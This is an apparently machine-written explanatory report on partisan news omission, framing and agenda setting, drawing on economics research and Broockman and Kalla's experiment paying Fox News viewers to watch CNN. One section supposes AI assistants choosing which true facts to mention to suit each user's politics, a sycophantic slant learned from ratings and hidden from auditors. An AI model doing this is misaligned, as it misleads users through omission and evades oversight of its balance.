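# What research on partisan news omission suggests about AI assistants that choose which true facts to mention

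## How can a source mislead by choosing among true facts?

Media bias is a news outlet's systematic tendency to report events in a way that favours one political side. An outlet can mislead through its choice of which true facts to report, as well as through lies or loaded language. Economists, political scientists and communication scholars have studied this kind of selection for decades. AI assistants such as ChatGPT now make similar choices when they answer questions about public affairs.

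In an invented city, the mayor has just finished a year in office. Homicides fell by 12 per cent, a new tram line opened on schedule, the city ended the year with a surplus, and builders completed 600 subsidised flats. In the same year, a burst main left 40,000 people without running water for nine days, auditors found that the city had paid for road repairs nobody carried out, the school-repair programme missed its deadline, and the number of people sleeping on the streets rose by a fifth. The Courier, which supports the mayor's party, prints only the good news, while the Herald, which supports the opposition, prints only the bad. Courier readers conclude that the mayor deserves another term, and Herald readers conclude that she should resign. Readers of either paper could check its claims one at a time and find no errors.

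In *Language in Thought and Action*, the linguist S. I. Hayakawa compared what people learn through words to a map of a territory they have not seen. He wrote that a person can get a false map from someone else or by misreading a true one. Courier readers have made a false map of the mayor's year from true reports.

### The terms, applied to the mayor's year

Distortion means reporting a fact inaccurately, as the Courier's editor would if he falsely wrote that the water came back after two days. Omission means leaving a fact out, as he does when he never mentions the burst main. Selective emphasis means giving some true and relevant facts prominence while playing down or omitting others, so that the whole misleads. If he buried the outage in one line on page 14, under a full page about the tram, most readers would get much the same impression as if he had left it out.

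Framing is harder to define, because scholars use the word in a wide and a narrow sense. *Framing* (Entman, 1993) gives the standard wide definition, in which to frame is to select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them more salient, to promote a particular definition of the problem, account of its causes, moral judgement or remedy. Entman added that what a frame leaves out may guide an audience as much as what it includes. By that definition, the Courier's list of successes is a frame, and omission is one way to build it.

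Scheufele and Tewksbury (2007), in *Framing, Agenda Setting, and Priming*, prefer a narrower sense, in which framing concerns how a communicator presents an issue. They object that researchers who compare a message about financial risks with one about social consequences have changed the content, and that a term this broad would cover most of persuasion. Cacciatore, Scheufele and Iyengar make a similar complaint about the term's overlap with neighbouring concepts. This report uses the narrow sense because, if framing included omission, we could not ask which of the two did more to change a belief. Framing here means presenting the same facts so that one interpretation or consideration stands out. "Crews restored water to 40,000 people in nine days" and "40,000 people went nine days without water" contain the same information. Likewise, a reporter can present the city's surplus as a sign of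 prudence or as money that should have been spent on the pipes.

Agenda setting concerns how much coverage an issue gets. Suppose both papers eventually print all eight facts, but over the year the Courier runs sixty stories on crime and two on water. Its readers will tend to think crime is the more important issue for the city. In Scheufele and Tewksbury's account of the theory, this effect comes from the attention readers give an issue, not from the information in the stories. An issue that people have spent time on comes to mind more easily.

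Priming is often understood as an extension of agenda setting. It means making people give more weight to a consideration they already hold when they judge something. When asked to rate the mayor, Courier readers rely on the homicide figures because those come to mind first. They may remember the dry taps but give them little weight.

In partisan coverage filtering, an outlet reports or omits information according to whether it helps the outlet's political side, and readers have no first-hand experience to alert them to what is missing. The term is used by the political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla, who paid regular Fox News viewers to watch CNN in 2020. In an interview with Picot in *Priority Theme Spotlight*, they said that Fox News was far less likely than CNN to cover Donald Trump's failures over COVID-19, while CNN was far less likely than Fox News to cover his part in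 the agreements that normalised relations between Israel, the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. Their working paper, in a passage that Mediaite's *What Happens To Fox News Viewers When They Are Paid to Watch* quotes, distinguishes filtering from agenda setting and framing, and says earlier research had emphasised it less.

These mechanisms overlap in practice. An editor who drops every story about water both filters the news and sets an agenda that leaves water out. The mechanisms differ in their effect on the reader, who may not know a fact, may know it but consider it less important, or may know it but interpret it differently.

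### Filtering and distortion in economics

*Media Bias in the Marketplace* (Gentzkow, Shapiro and Stone, 2014), a review of economic theory, divides bias into "outright distortion" and "filtering of information". An outlet distorts when it could report exactly what it found but reports something else. It filters when its report can't hold all the facts it gathered, so it has to select a few of them or reduce them to a coarse summary, such as an endorsement.

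They count unnecessary omission as distortion, as well as false statements. In their example, an outlet that learns of a scandal in one of two parties can either report it or publish nothing, but it cannot invent one. An outlet is biased relative to a rival if it hides one party's scandals more often than the rival does and the other party's less often. By these terms, the Courier's editor filters if he has eight items and his page holds only four. He distorts if the page has room for all eight and he still leaves out the burst main. A reader can seldom tell which happened. From here on, "distortion" keeps its narrower meaning of misstating a fact, and "omission" means leaving a fact out, whether or not there was room for it.

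Gentzkow and colleagues compare how three outlets began their reports on a battle that American troops fought in the Iraqi city of Samarra in late 2003. Only Fox News mentioned that the troops had captured eight Iraqis, only the *New York Times* reported that Iraqis were angry, and only Al Jazeera reported that the corpses in the local hospital were those of civilians. Fox News gave the death toll as "at least 54", while the *Times* gave it as "as many as 54". Gentzkow and Shapiro (2013), in *Ideology in the News Media*, add that the outlets also differed in how much credibility they gave the American military's account. None of these differences required a false statement. If Fox News had reported that there were no civilian bodies in the hospital, either its report or Al Jazeera's would have been false.

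The formal definition of bias in the 2014 review turns on what the audience expects. Write μ(*n*|σ) for the probability that a reader gives to the right-wing side being correct, once she has seen report *n* from an outlet that she believes follows strategy σ. Strategy σ is then biased to the right of another strategy σ′ if a reader who expects σ′ would end up with beliefs further to the right when the outlet in fact follows σ. (More exactly, the resulting distribution of her beliefs has to dominate the one she would have had under σ′, and both strategies have to use the same set of possible reports and rank them in the same order.)

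A newspaper's silence misleads a reader to the extent that the paper hides more than she expects. Suppose that a serious failure occurs in four years out of ten, and that the Courier has printed nothing about one this year. A reader who believes the paper prints every failure will put the chance that one occurred at zero. If she believes it hides half of them, she will put the chance at 0.4 × 0.5 / (0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6), or 25 per cent. If she believes it hides them all, she learns nothing from its silence and stays at 40 per cent. The underlying mistake, which psychologists and economists call selection neglect, is to treat the information one was shown as if it were complete or a fair sample.

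Filtering can also leave a paper almost as accurate as before, which may help explain why readers put up with it. In the review's model of a coarse summary, the outlet sees a finely graded signal and must publish one of two verdicts. Imagine that the Courier's editor scores each year on a long scale and prints either "good year" or "bad year", that the two kinds of year are equally common, and that with an honest cut-off he is right 80 per cent of the time. Now he lowers the cut-off so that a tenth of the years he would have called bad are called good. Under the model, he is still right 79.6 per cent of the time, because only the years closest to the cut-off get a different verdict. If he had instead started with only a good-or-bad signal, also 80 per cent reliable, and reported a tenth of the bad signals as good, his accuracy would have dropped to 77 per cent. So a reader who wants correct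 verdicts has little reason to leave a lightly filtered paper. But the errors now favour the mayor, because with the lowered cut-off the editor gets about 85 in 100 good years right and only 75 in 100 bad ones.

### What makes a selection slanted

Every report leaves out almost everything that happened. A mayor's year contains thousands of contracts, votes and repairs, and an editor with 800 words has to drop nearly all of them. Gentzkow and colleagues quote the political economist Anthony Downs, who concluded in 1957 that "there is no such thing as purely objective reporting". They treat bias as relative, so one outlet can be to the right of another, but calling an outlet unbiased makes sense only in special cases. They also don't give a reporting rule special standing because it falls in the middle. A newspaper that matched each of the mayor's failures with a success would badly mislead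 readers if she had emptied the pension fund and opened a tram line that year.

If every source leaves facts out and balance doesn't rule out slant, a charge of slant has to rest on how the editor chose. A selection is slanted when the editor chooses facts by whom they help rather than by how much they matter to the question. This suggests a test that needs no neutral standard, which is to ask whether the editor would have made the same choice if the mayor belonged to another party. If the Courier's editor would have put the nine-day outage on the front page under an opposition mayor, its importance cannot explain why he left it out under this one.

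Some editors who look biased pass the test. An editor who drops the school-repair story because a hurricane struck that morning has left out something important, but he would have dropped it under any mayor. A page that reports only failures may describe a year that contained little else. But an editor who sincerely finds the other side's failures more newsworthy still fails, because the test depends on whether his selection follows party, whatever his motive.

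Comparing how a source covers similar events involving each party is hard, because no two events are exactly alike and people disagree, often along party lines, about which facts matter to a question. A single article is therefore weak evidence of bias, and any judgment has to rest on many stories of comparable importance.

### What an AI assistant selects

An assistant asked "How did the mayor do this year?" must choose among true facts, as the Courier editor does, but in less space. It may first decide what to search for and which results to open. It then decides which facts to include, in what order, with how much detail and with which caveats. When it summarises the auditors' report, it keeps some findings and drops others. If a user wants a morning news briefing, it picks a handful of stories out of hundreds, much as a news desk does. Unlike a broadcast with a fixed length, an assistant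 can nearly always add another sentence. This matters for the economists' distinction between filtering and hiding, because lack of room is a weaker excuse for what an assistant leaves out, although the user's patience still limits the answer's length.

Such an assistant might favour one side for every user, so that everyone who asks about the mayor hears about the tram and the homicide figures. Or it might favour each user's own side, so that someone who writes "our mayor has been wonderful, how was her year?" hears about the successes, while someone who has been complaining about city hall hears about the burst main and the phantom repairs.

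Audience tailoring means changing an answer according to who seems to be asking. It is often harmless. A parent who asks about the schools and a shopkeeper who asks about the water need different facts because they asked different questions. Tailoring becomes slanted when both ask the same question and get different facts because of their politics. This is close to sycophancy, an AI model's tendency to say what the user appears to want to hear.

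Gentzkow and Shapiro draw a similar contrast in the economics of news. They separate supply-side causes of bias, such as the aims of owners, journalists and governments, from demand-side causes, which lie in what the audience wants or already believes. In their own demand-side model, a reader who is unsure how good a paper is will reasonably trust it more when its reports fit what she already thinks, even if she doesn't enjoy flattery. If she is convinced that the mayor is honest, a story about phantom repairs makes her doubt the paper. An outlet that wants a reputation for accuracy therefore has an incentive to slant its reports towards its customers' beliefs. Training an assistant on users' ratings could create the same incentive. The assistant could also cater to each user individually because it writes each answer separately, whereas the Courier prints one edition and can only cater to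 its readership as a whole.

News audiences can end up in a similar position through selective exposure, the tendency to choose sources that agree with them. The mayor's supporters buy the Courier, while her critics buy the Herald. These readers at least know that they bought different papers, and they can pick up the other one if they are curious. Two people who ask the same assistant the same question, however, may well assume that they got the same answer.

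A slant fitted to each user's politics is also harder to measure. If half of an assistant's users hear only about the mayor's successes and the other half only about failures, half of the facts it gives out favour the mayor, and an auditor who looks at the average will see balance. To detect the slant, the auditor would have to vary the apparent politics of the person asking. The effects on opinion would probably differ too. A slant common to all users would push their opinions in one direction, while a fitted one would tend to keep their opinions where they are or move them further apart.

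Developers' promises bear mostly on the common slant. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which introduces a revision of the company's published rules for how its models should behave, says the models should avoid steering users with an agenda. According to Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI's New Model Spec Update*, those rules forbid steering by selectively emphasising or omitting key perspectives, so a question about climate policy should bring out both the economic and the environmental arguments. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* commits the company never to use system messages (standing instructions that an operator gives the model) to intentionally compromise objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT. These are statements of intent, not measurements of how the models behave. The commitment on system messages also does not cover unintended slant, and a model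 could learn to please each user without anyone having an agenda.

Researchers know far more about channels and newspapers than about assistants, because they have had decades to count stories and run experiments that change what people watch or read. Those audiences mostly chose a source whose politics they could guess, and everyone who chose it saw the same stories. Someone using an assistant asks her own question, can ask a follow-up, and may not know which side the answer favours, if any. It is therefore unclear how far the evidence about channels applies to assistants.

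## Do news outlets choose stories by party, and do audiences follow?

To show that an outlet chooses stories by party, a researcher needs a list of what it could have reported, because its own coverage doesn't reveal the stories it left out. Scientific American's *Going beyond Fair and Balanced* reports that Tim Groeling, a political scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, has tried to solve this problem of the "unobserved population" of stories. The most convincing studies start from a record that the outlets' editors did not choose, such as criminal investigations or official statistics, and check how much of it each outlet covered.

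Measured this way, American outlets select stories partly by party, though most of the differences are a matter of degree. Newspapers gave the other side's troubles more space, but researchers have much less evidence that outlets hid their own side's troubles altogether. Audiences follow the news in one respect. When an issue gets more coverage, people come to think it more important or talk about it more.

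### Scandals and unemployment

Puglisi and Snyder (2010), in *Newspaper Coverage of Political Scandals*, listed 32 financial scandals from 1997 to 2007, 13 involving Democrats and 19 involving Republicans. They took the cases from the FBI, the Justice Department and congressional ethics committees rather than from newspapers, because a list based on news coverage would have missed any scandal the press ignored. They then searched the archives of 213 newspapers for articles that named the politician alongside a word such as "guilty", "prison" or "scandal", and divided each paper's count by its total output. They measured each paper's political leaning by the candidates it had endorsed, after adjusting for editors' general tendency to favor incumbents and experienced candidates.

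Newspapers that tended to endorse one party gave relatively more coverage to the other party's scandals. A paper one standard deviation (a usual measure of spread) more Democratic than another tilted its coverage towards Republican scandals by a further 26 per cent of the average amount. One standard deviation is roughly the distance from the *Chicago Tribune* to the *Denver Post*, or from the *Denver Post* to the *New York Times*. The tilt was about as large in news articles as in editorials.

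The difference is small in absolute terms. An average scandal accounted for about 2.5 articles in every 10,000, so a paper that printed 40,000 articles while a scandal lasted would have run about ten on it. A 26 per cent gap would be two or three articles. Regular readers of either paper would probably have heard of the scandal, but readers of one would have seen it mentioned more often, so the study measures emphasis more than omission.

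Unemployment figures are a second outside record, because the government publishes them every month whoever is president. Larcinese, Puglisi and Snyder (2010), in *Partisan Bias in Economic News*, compared official economic figures with coverage in 101 newspapers from 1996 to 2005, under Bill Clinton and then George W. Bush. They tested whether the extra coverage a paper gave unemployment when it was high depended on the president's party. For each extra percentage point of unemployment, the fifth of papers that most favoured Republicans in their endorsements ran about 10 per cent more stories on it under Clinton than under Bush, while the fifth that most favoured Democrats ran about 7 per cent fewer.

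The study covers only two presidents, so something else that happened under Bush could have pushed unemployment off the front page, though it would have had to affect Republican-leaning and Democratic-leaning papers differently to produce this pattern. The bigger weakness is that the pattern doesn't extend to every economic issue. Larcinese and colleagues found no partisan difference in stories about inflation, and their result for the trade deficit disappeared when they dropped the *New York Times*. Coverage of the budget deficit varied with the politics of a paper's readers but not with its endorsements, and that result weakened when they used the previous quarter's deficit. Unemployment was the most heavily covered of the four issues, and voters were much more likely to name it than inflation or trade as the country's main problem, so partisan editors may have had the most to gain from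 that issue.

### Whose politics does the selection follow?

Editors might choose stories to suit themselves or to suit their readers. Researchers can try to tell these apart because newspapers and their readers often disagree. In Puglisi and Snyder's scandal study, the correlation between a paper's endorsements and the voting record of the area where it sold was only about 0.3. Scandal coverage followed endorsements wherever the politician came from, but followed readers' politics only when the politician was local. Perhaps readers who enjoy news of the other party's scandals don't miss it when they have never heard of the politician involved.

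Before 1965, the *Los Angeles Times* gave more coverage to high unemployment and inflation under Democratic presidents than under Republican ones. After 1965, the difference disappeared. Otis Chandler, whose family owned the paper, had become publisher in 1960 and wanted to end its reputation as a Republican paper. California's voters had not moved towards the Democrats nearly as fast as the paper's endorsements had, which suggests that the change came from the newsroom. This is only one paper, and Larcinese and colleagues present it as an illustration.

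Gentzkow and Shapiro reached a different conclusion about American dailies in 2005. They scored each paper by whether its language resembled that of Republicans or Democrats in Congress, and found that readers' politics explained a meaningful part of the slant, while the owner's identity mattered much less. Both findings can be true, because a paper might use the phrases its readers use while its editors' politics still influence how often it covers a scandal. Neither study randomly assigned editors or readers to newspapers, and Puglisi and Snyder say their correlations cannot establish a cause on either side.

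### Polls that the networks had paid for

Groeling's own study comes closer to showing an outlet leaving something out. Television networks commission polls on the president's approval rating and then decide whether to mention the results on air, so a network that omits a result almost certainly knew about it. Groeling collected the approval polls that ABC, CBS, NBC and Fox News commissioned between January 1997 and February 2008 and checked which ones their evening news programmes reported.

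CBS was 35 per cent less likely to report a five-point fall in Clinton's approval than a five-point rise. For Bush, it was 33 per cent more likely to report the fall than the rise. *Special Report* on Fox News was 67 per cent less likely to report a rise than a fall for Clinton, and 36 per cent more likely to report a rise than a fall for Bush. ABC and NBC leaned the same way as CBS, according to Scientific American. The statistical strength of the results varied, but the Fox News result was significant in the most tightly controlled of Groeling's three models.

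Comparing rises with falls of the same size matters because journalists prefer to report change. The blog post *News as selection bias* describes research in which opinion polls that showed larger changes were more likely to be reported, even when the changes were within the margin of error. If Clinton's ratings had moved more in one direction than the other, a network with no partisan preference might have looked partisan.

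The results are hard to generalise. Shi (2019) later applied a similar test to coverage of Barack Obama and Donald Trump on the three traditional networks, and found that NBC preferred negative polls about Obama and positive ones about Trump, the opposite of what Groeling found for NBC. NBC may have changed, or the test may reflect something other than party. For instance, any producer might find a rise more surprising than a fall when a president's ratings are low.

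### Story choice online and on cable

Baum and Groeling (2008), in *New Media and the Polarization of American Political Discourse*, studied each day's political news as a whole rather than a single topic. They collected every story in the "top political news" sections of two news agencies, the Associated Press and Reuters, in the months before the 2006 midterm elections and just after them. They then checked which of those stories the agencies promoted to their main news pages, and which appeared on FoxNews.com, the left-wing site Daily Kos and the right-wing site Free Republic. They found more partisan filtering on those three sites, while the agencies relied more on traditional standards of newsworthiness.

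This record is broader than a list of scandals, but journalists still chose what went into it. A story that both agencies missed or avoided would not be in the record, so the comparison can't show whether Fox News or Daily Kos ignored it. The comparison does show that the more partisan sites chose differently from the same stories, but not whether the agencies' own selection was fair.

An outlet's coverage can also fail to match events without favouring a party. *Assumed Transmission in Political Science* compares *New York Times* coverage of American war deaths in five major conflicts with the number of deaths. The amount of coverage was unrelated to how many Americans had recently died. Readers who judged the course of a war by how often the newspaper mentioned casualties would have been badly misled, although the mismatch alone does not show whether the newspaper favoured a party.

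The largest datasets mostly measure how outlets covered stories rather than which stories they chose. *Measuring partisan media bias in US Newscasts from 2001-2012* (Bernhardt, Dewenter and Thomas, 2022) analysed the tone of more than 815,000 news items about Democrats and Republicans on ABC, CBS, NBC and Fox News, and found partisan coverage on all four. *Media Slant and Public Policy Views* (Djourelova, Durante and colleagues, 2024) used the language model GPT-4 to classify evening segments on Fox News and its left-leaning rival MSNBC from 2010 to 2022, beginning with 57,914 segments that mentioned climate change, immigration, gun control or abortion. The share that took a left-leaning position was between 37 and 54 percentage points higher on MSNBC, depending on the topic.

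Those gaps of 37 to 54 points are far larger than the ones for scandals and unemployment, but they don't measure how much channels filter coverage by party. A count of stances includes only segments that aired, so it can't show which events a channel skipped. Two channels could cover the same court ruling on abortion and end up at opposite ends of the scale because their hosts argued about it differently. Broockman and Kalla's word counts for Fox News and CNN in 2020 measure filtering more directly, because they compare how much each channel said about particular subjects.

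### Do audiences adopt the news's priorities?

Puglisi and Snyder trace research on agenda setting to a study of voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, during the 1968 presidential campaign. In it, the communication scholars Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw asked 100 undecided voters which problems the government should concentrate on, and measured how much attention the newspapers, magazines and television newscasts serving the town gave each campaign issue. The voters' ranking of the issues matched the news media's almost exactly, with a correlation above 0.95, where 1 would be a perfect match.

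The match can't show that the news caused the voters' priorities. Editors may have covered what they knew their audience was worried about, and voters and editors may both have been responding to the same events, such as the Vietnam War in 1968. McCombs and Shaw also covered only five broad issues, and they compared the voters as a group with the news as a whole. They did not show that voters who saw more stories about crime cared more about crime than voters who saw fewer.

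Shanto Iyengar, Mark Peters and Donald Kinder dealt with these problems by changing the news themselves. In experiments published in 1982, they randomly assigned residents of New Haven, Connecticut, to watch different versions of the network evening news, one newscast a day for several days. The participants believed they were seeing ordinary recordings of the previous evening's programme, but the researchers had added stories about a particular problem to some versions and kept such stories out of others. Participants rated the importance of several national problems before the first newscast and again after the last.

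People who saw extra stories about weaknesses in American defence came to rate defence as more important, and extra stories about pollution had the same effect on ratings of pollution. Extra stories about inflation made no clear difference, probably because participants already considered it one of the country's most serious problems. The researchers assigned the versions at random, so neither prior interest nor outside events can easily explain the changes. But each experiment involved only a few dozen people in one city, and they watched what the researchers gave them, whereas at home some would have changed the channel.

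In 2017, Gary King, Benjamin Schneer and Ariel White published the first comparable experiment on news that reached the public in the normal way. They had spent nearly five years persuading 48 mostly small American outlets to help them, and 33 took part in the main experiment. In each round, two to five outlets agreed to write articles on a subject within one of 11 policy areas, such as immigration, climate or education. The researchers picked two consecutive weeks in which they expected the rest of the news to be similar, then randomly chose which week the articles would appear. The outlets kept control of what they wrote. After 35 rounds, the researchers could compare 35 weeks with the extra articles to 35 weeks without them.

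About three extra articles per round raised the number of Twitter posts in the policy area by 19.4 per cent on the first day. Over the week, the articles led to about 13,000 additional posts, which is 62.7 per cent of a normal day's volume, or 10.4 per cent of a week's. The increase came partly from more people posting. The effect was similar among Democrats and Republicans and had faded to roughly zero by the sixth day.

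The researchers chose weeks they expected to be quiet, and the same articles might have gone unnoticed during a war or an election. People who post about policy on Twitter aren't typical of the public. A post shows that someone took up a subject, which is related to thinking it important but isn't the same. Still, the experiment supports the New Haven result where it was weakest, because these readers came across the articles in their ordinary lives and could have ignored them.

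### Importance is not yet belief

Larcinese and colleagues quote the political scientist Bernard Cohen, who wrote in 1963 that the press is much better at telling readers what to think *about* than what to think. The experiments support his claim that the press influences what readers think about. But a Courier reader who now ranks crime first among the city's problems may still know exactly how many homicides there were and how long the water was off.

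Her new priorities can still change her verdict on the mayor through priming, which works on facts she already has. Omission, by contrast, can leave people with a false answer to a factual question. A Fox News viewer who heard when Clinton's approval fell but not when it rose might have concluded that it was falling steadily, which polls would have disproved.

None of the three audience studies asked that kind of question as its main test. McCombs and Shaw asked about priorities, the New Haven researchers asked people to rate problems, and King and his colleagues counted posts. King's team found that the balance of opinion in the posts moved 2.3 percentage points toward the view in the articles, but they note that people who already agreed may have posted more without anyone changing their mind.

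The experimenters in New Haven varied how much news people saw about pollution, but they didn't leave out one party's failures as a partisan editor would. The content studies measured partisan selection but didn't follow any readers. To test how partisan selection affects audiences, a study would have to randomly assign people to watch either an outlet that selects stories by party or a rival, then ask them about events that only one of the two had covered.

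## What happened when Fox News viewers were paid to watch CNN?

In September 2020, two months before the presidential election between Donald Trump and Joe Biden, Broockman and Kalla paid randomly chosen Fox News viewers to watch CNN on some evenings, then compared them with viewers who got no such payment. After four weeks, the paid viewers had different beliefs about the pandemic, the protests over policing and the candidates, and they felt slightly less warmly towards Trump. They remained conservative Republicans, and the researchers found no effect on how they voted. By late November, most of the differences had faded.

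The researchers first described the experiment in a working paper, posted in April 2022 before peer review, and then in a 2025 *Journal of Politics* article, *Consuming Cross-cutting Media Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes* (Broockman and Kalla, 2025). Most of the figures journalists reported, including the percentage-point changes below, come from the working paper.

### Finding viewers who would switch

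Many people misremember how much television they watch, so Broockman and Kalla used data from internet-connected televisions, as they told Picot, to find households that watched a lot of Fox News and very little CNN or MSNBC. According to CJR's *On media diets, partisan filtering, and getting uncomfortable* (2022), they looked for registered voters who watched Fox News for between 500 and 14,400 minutes a month (about two hours a week to eight hours a day) and CNN for less than 30 minutes a month. They then wrote to these households, inviting them to take a paid online survey about their politics and viewing habits.

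In a second survey, the researchers mentioned that some people might earn extra money in September by watching a new channel and answering questions about it. Participants could choose up to seven prime-time hours a week when they would be willing to watch CNN. Lempinen (2022) reports in *When Fox News viewers flip to CNN, their opinions shift too* that 763 people agreed to at least one hour. The researchers then randomly assigned 304 of them to a group they would pay to watch CNN and 459 to a control group. Everyone in both groups had agreed to watch CNN, so willingness to switch can't explain any later difference between them. The researchers also randomised whole households, so people who shared a television were in the same group.

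The paid group could earn $15 an hour for up to seven hours of CNN a week, from 31 August to 25 September. They watched an average of 5.8 hours a week, about 23 hours in all, which would have earned them roughly $350 each. The researchers sent both groups five surveys at random times during the month. The paid group's surveys included quiz questions to check that they were watching the programme they had signed up for, such as which guest had just appeared, and they had to answer correctly to be paid.

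Participants answered an average of 12.4 of the 15 quiz questions correctly, with a median of 14, according to a passage of the working paper quoted in Mendel's *Study*, a thread on the forum Metabunk. Most people therefore seem to have watched closely, while a minority scored low enough to pull the average down. According to the same thread, participants watched the CNN shows of Erin Burnett, Anderson Cooper, Chris Cuomo and Don Lemon, which aired at the same hours as the Fox News shows of Martha MacCallum, Tucker Carlson, Sean Hannity and Laura Ingraham. These are evening shows built around a host, so the experiment provides little evidence about either channel's daytime news.

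The participants seemed hard to persuade. According to the working paper, as quoted by the fact-checking site Truth or Fiction, their average age was 54, 95 per cent were white, 92 per cent called themselves Republicans and 90 per cent had voted in 2016. They said they watched 14 hours of Fox News a week. Even if every hour of CNN had replaced an hour of Fox News, the average paid viewer would still have watched about eight hours of Fox News each week. Broockman and Kalla never told the paid group to stop watching Fox News, and they acknowledge that some people may have recorded its programmes for later. The experiment therefore tested the effect of watching both channels, and viewers who gave up Fox News altogether might have changed more.

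### What the two channels covered that month

Broockman and Kalla also analysed transcripts of both channels and counted how many words each spent on particular subjects. Truth or Fiction and Taylor (2022), in *Over 700 Fox News viewers were paid to watch CNN*, report these counts:

| Subject | Words on CNN | Words on Fox News |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's failures to protect the country and his supporters from COVID-19 | 21,244 | 2,086 |
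| Severity of COVID-19, including long COVID | 10,251 | 709 |
| Negative consequences of "extreme racial ideologies" and protests | 1,712 | 15,003 |
| Democrats' support for such ideologies and protests | about 1,300 | over 15,000 |

At an ordinary speaking pace of 150 words a minute, CNN's total coverage of the disease's severity would take more than an hour to read aloud, and Fox News's less than five minutes. Fox News did cover the pandemic, spending a good deal of time on reasons to think the virus was not very dangerous and on what Trump had done to protect people. But Broockman told Lempinen that the network gave viewers essentially no information about how much higher infection rates were in the United States than in other countries.

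CNN also left out news. In mid-September, in the third week of the experiment, Israel signed the Abraham Accords with the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. Kalla said on CNN that Fox News had covered the agreements about 15 times as much as CNN had. According to CJR, the presenter, Brian Stelter, accused him of "both-sides-ism". Kalla replied that viewers need to see all types of information.

These gaps are far larger than the 26 per cent tilt that Puglisi and Snyder found in newspapers' scandal coverage, but the two measures aren't equivalent. Puglisi and Snyder averaged over ten years of officially recorded scandals, whereas Broockman and Kalla compared two channels during one month of an election campaign, on subjects the channels had made prominent. Some of Broockman and Kalla's categories also contain a judgement. A Fox News producer might object that "Trump's failures" assumes he failed,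 and a CNN producer could say the same about "extreme racial ideologies". The Abraham Accords are a cleaner case, because both channels could have reported the same event on the same day.

The transcripts also cover only one month under one president, so they can't show how the channels would have covered the news under a Democrat. Fox News might have played down a pandemic then too, but coverage of the Abraham Accords suggests otherwise, because in that case it was CNN that gave little time to news that helped Trump.

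The channels also covered some of the same subjects differently. Both reported on voting by mail, which many states had expanded because of the pandemic. CNN described it as largely secure, while Fox News said it was highly vulnerable to fraud, according to Yale Alumni Magazine's *Changing the channel*. Fox News also consistently implied that Biden supported defunding the police, although he had publicly said he opposed it. Viewers who switched to CNN therefore got different facts, different framing and fewer false claims about Biden together, so the experiment alone can't show how much of any effect came from omission.

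### What changed after four weeks

The researchers began surveying both groups again three days after the payments for watching CNN ended, and 744 of the 763 participants answered. Dropouts are unlikely to explain the results because there were so few.

Some of the changes concerned facts about the pandemic. Paid viewers were 5 percentage points more likely than the control group to accept that long COVID exists, and 6 points more likely to think other countries had controlled the virus better than the United States. They were also less likely to think that Trump's campaign was taking significant precautions at its rallies, a subject CNN covered heavily.

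Beliefs about Biden and his supporters changed as much or more. The paid viewers were 6 points less likely to believe Biden would end police funding, and 10 points less likely to believe his supporters were happy when police officers got shot. They were 13 points less likely to agree that, if Biden won, "we'll see many more police get shot by Black Lives Matter activists". They were also less likely to think Democrats were trying to steal the election with fraudulent postal ballots. PolitiFact adds that they became more aware of Trump's positions.

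A 13-point difference amounts to about 40 of the 304 paid viewers answering differently, and a 5-point difference to about 15. The smaller differences are close to the limit of what groups of this size can detect. On a question that divides people evenly, chance alone could easily produce a gap of up to 7 points between groups of 304 and 459. Researchers can narrow that margin by accounting for participants' answers before the experiment, and News Literacy Matters' *Can changing your media diet change your attitudes* (2022) describes the changes as statistically significant. Still, the 10- and 13-point results are more reliable than the 5-point one. The survey also covered many subjects, and journalists picked out the questions on which answers had changed most.

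The paid viewers' priorities also changed, consistent with the New Haven experiments on agenda setting. They were 11 points less likely to say it was more important for the president to contain violent protesters than to deal with the coronavirus. They also gave less importance overall to the issues that Fox News emphasised. The New Haven researchers added particular stories to a newscast, but these participants switched from one complete line-up to another, so the change could have come from seeing more about COVID-19 or less about protests.

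Opinions about policy and politicians changed less consistently. Support for voting by mail was 7 points higher in the paid group. The paid group also rated Trump about 3 points lower on a feeling thermometer from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm), and judged other Republican politicians more harshly. Broockman summed up the typical reaction as "I still like Trump, but maybe he could do a better job at this."

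The paid viewers were also more doubtful than the control group that Fox News would report on Trump's misdeeds, by 0.20 standard deviations. If answers followed a bell curve, that difference would move someone from the middle of the control group to about its 58th percentile for doubt. Broockman and Kalla think participants noticed partisan coverage filtering for themselves, after seeing on CNN what Fox News had left out. That is plausible, but CNN's hosts sometimes criticise Fox News on air, so some viewers may have heard the accusation there instead.

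The participants could also have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted, since they had spent a month earning money by answering questions about CNN, but some evidence points against this. Their payments for watching had ended by the last survey, and nobody lost money for still believing what Fox News had told them. The easiest way to please the researchers would have been to praise CNN, but the participants' opinion of the channel was no better than the control group's. The two groups also didn't differ on subjects that neither channel had covered directly, such as support for democratic norms.

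The quizzes may also have made the effects larger than the same number of hours of ordinary viewing would produce. People who expect questions about a programme probably pay closer attention to it than people who have it on while they cook.

### What stayed the same

The paid viewers were no more likely than the control group to stop calling themselves Republicans, and their trust in Biden did not rise. Their attitudes to race, policing and climate change were largely unchanged. Some of the largest changes in belief concerned violence against the police. Participants became less afraid of what would happen to officers under Biden, but they did not change their minds about how the police should work. Views on policing depend on more than expectations about one candidate, so a month of changed expectations may not have been enough to shift them.

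The experiment had no detectable effect on whom participants voted for in November. Broockman and Kalla had not expected an effect, and their experiment was poorly suited to detecting a small one. The election took place more than five weeks after the payments ended, and most people had gone back to Fox News by then. If watching CNN had led 2 in every 100 paid viewers to change their vote, that would have been six people. This result rules out a large change in votes, but it doesn't show that a partisan channel's coverage has no influence on elections.

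### Two months later

In late November, 727 participants answered a final survey, and the differences between the groups had largely disappeared. Yale Alumni Magazine reports that Kalla called the later data inconclusive but said many of the effects appeared to have dissipated.

The participants' viewing had mostly returned to normal too. Some told the researchers they were still watching CNN, but data from their televisions showed no statistically significant increase. The researchers also saw little sign of a lasting change in how much Fox News participants watched. Kalla concluded that viewers don't want to do the hard work of watching both sides and prefer the one "that makes them feel good". But the participants had years of habit behind them and were no longer being paid, so they might have gone back to a favourite non-political programme just as quickly.

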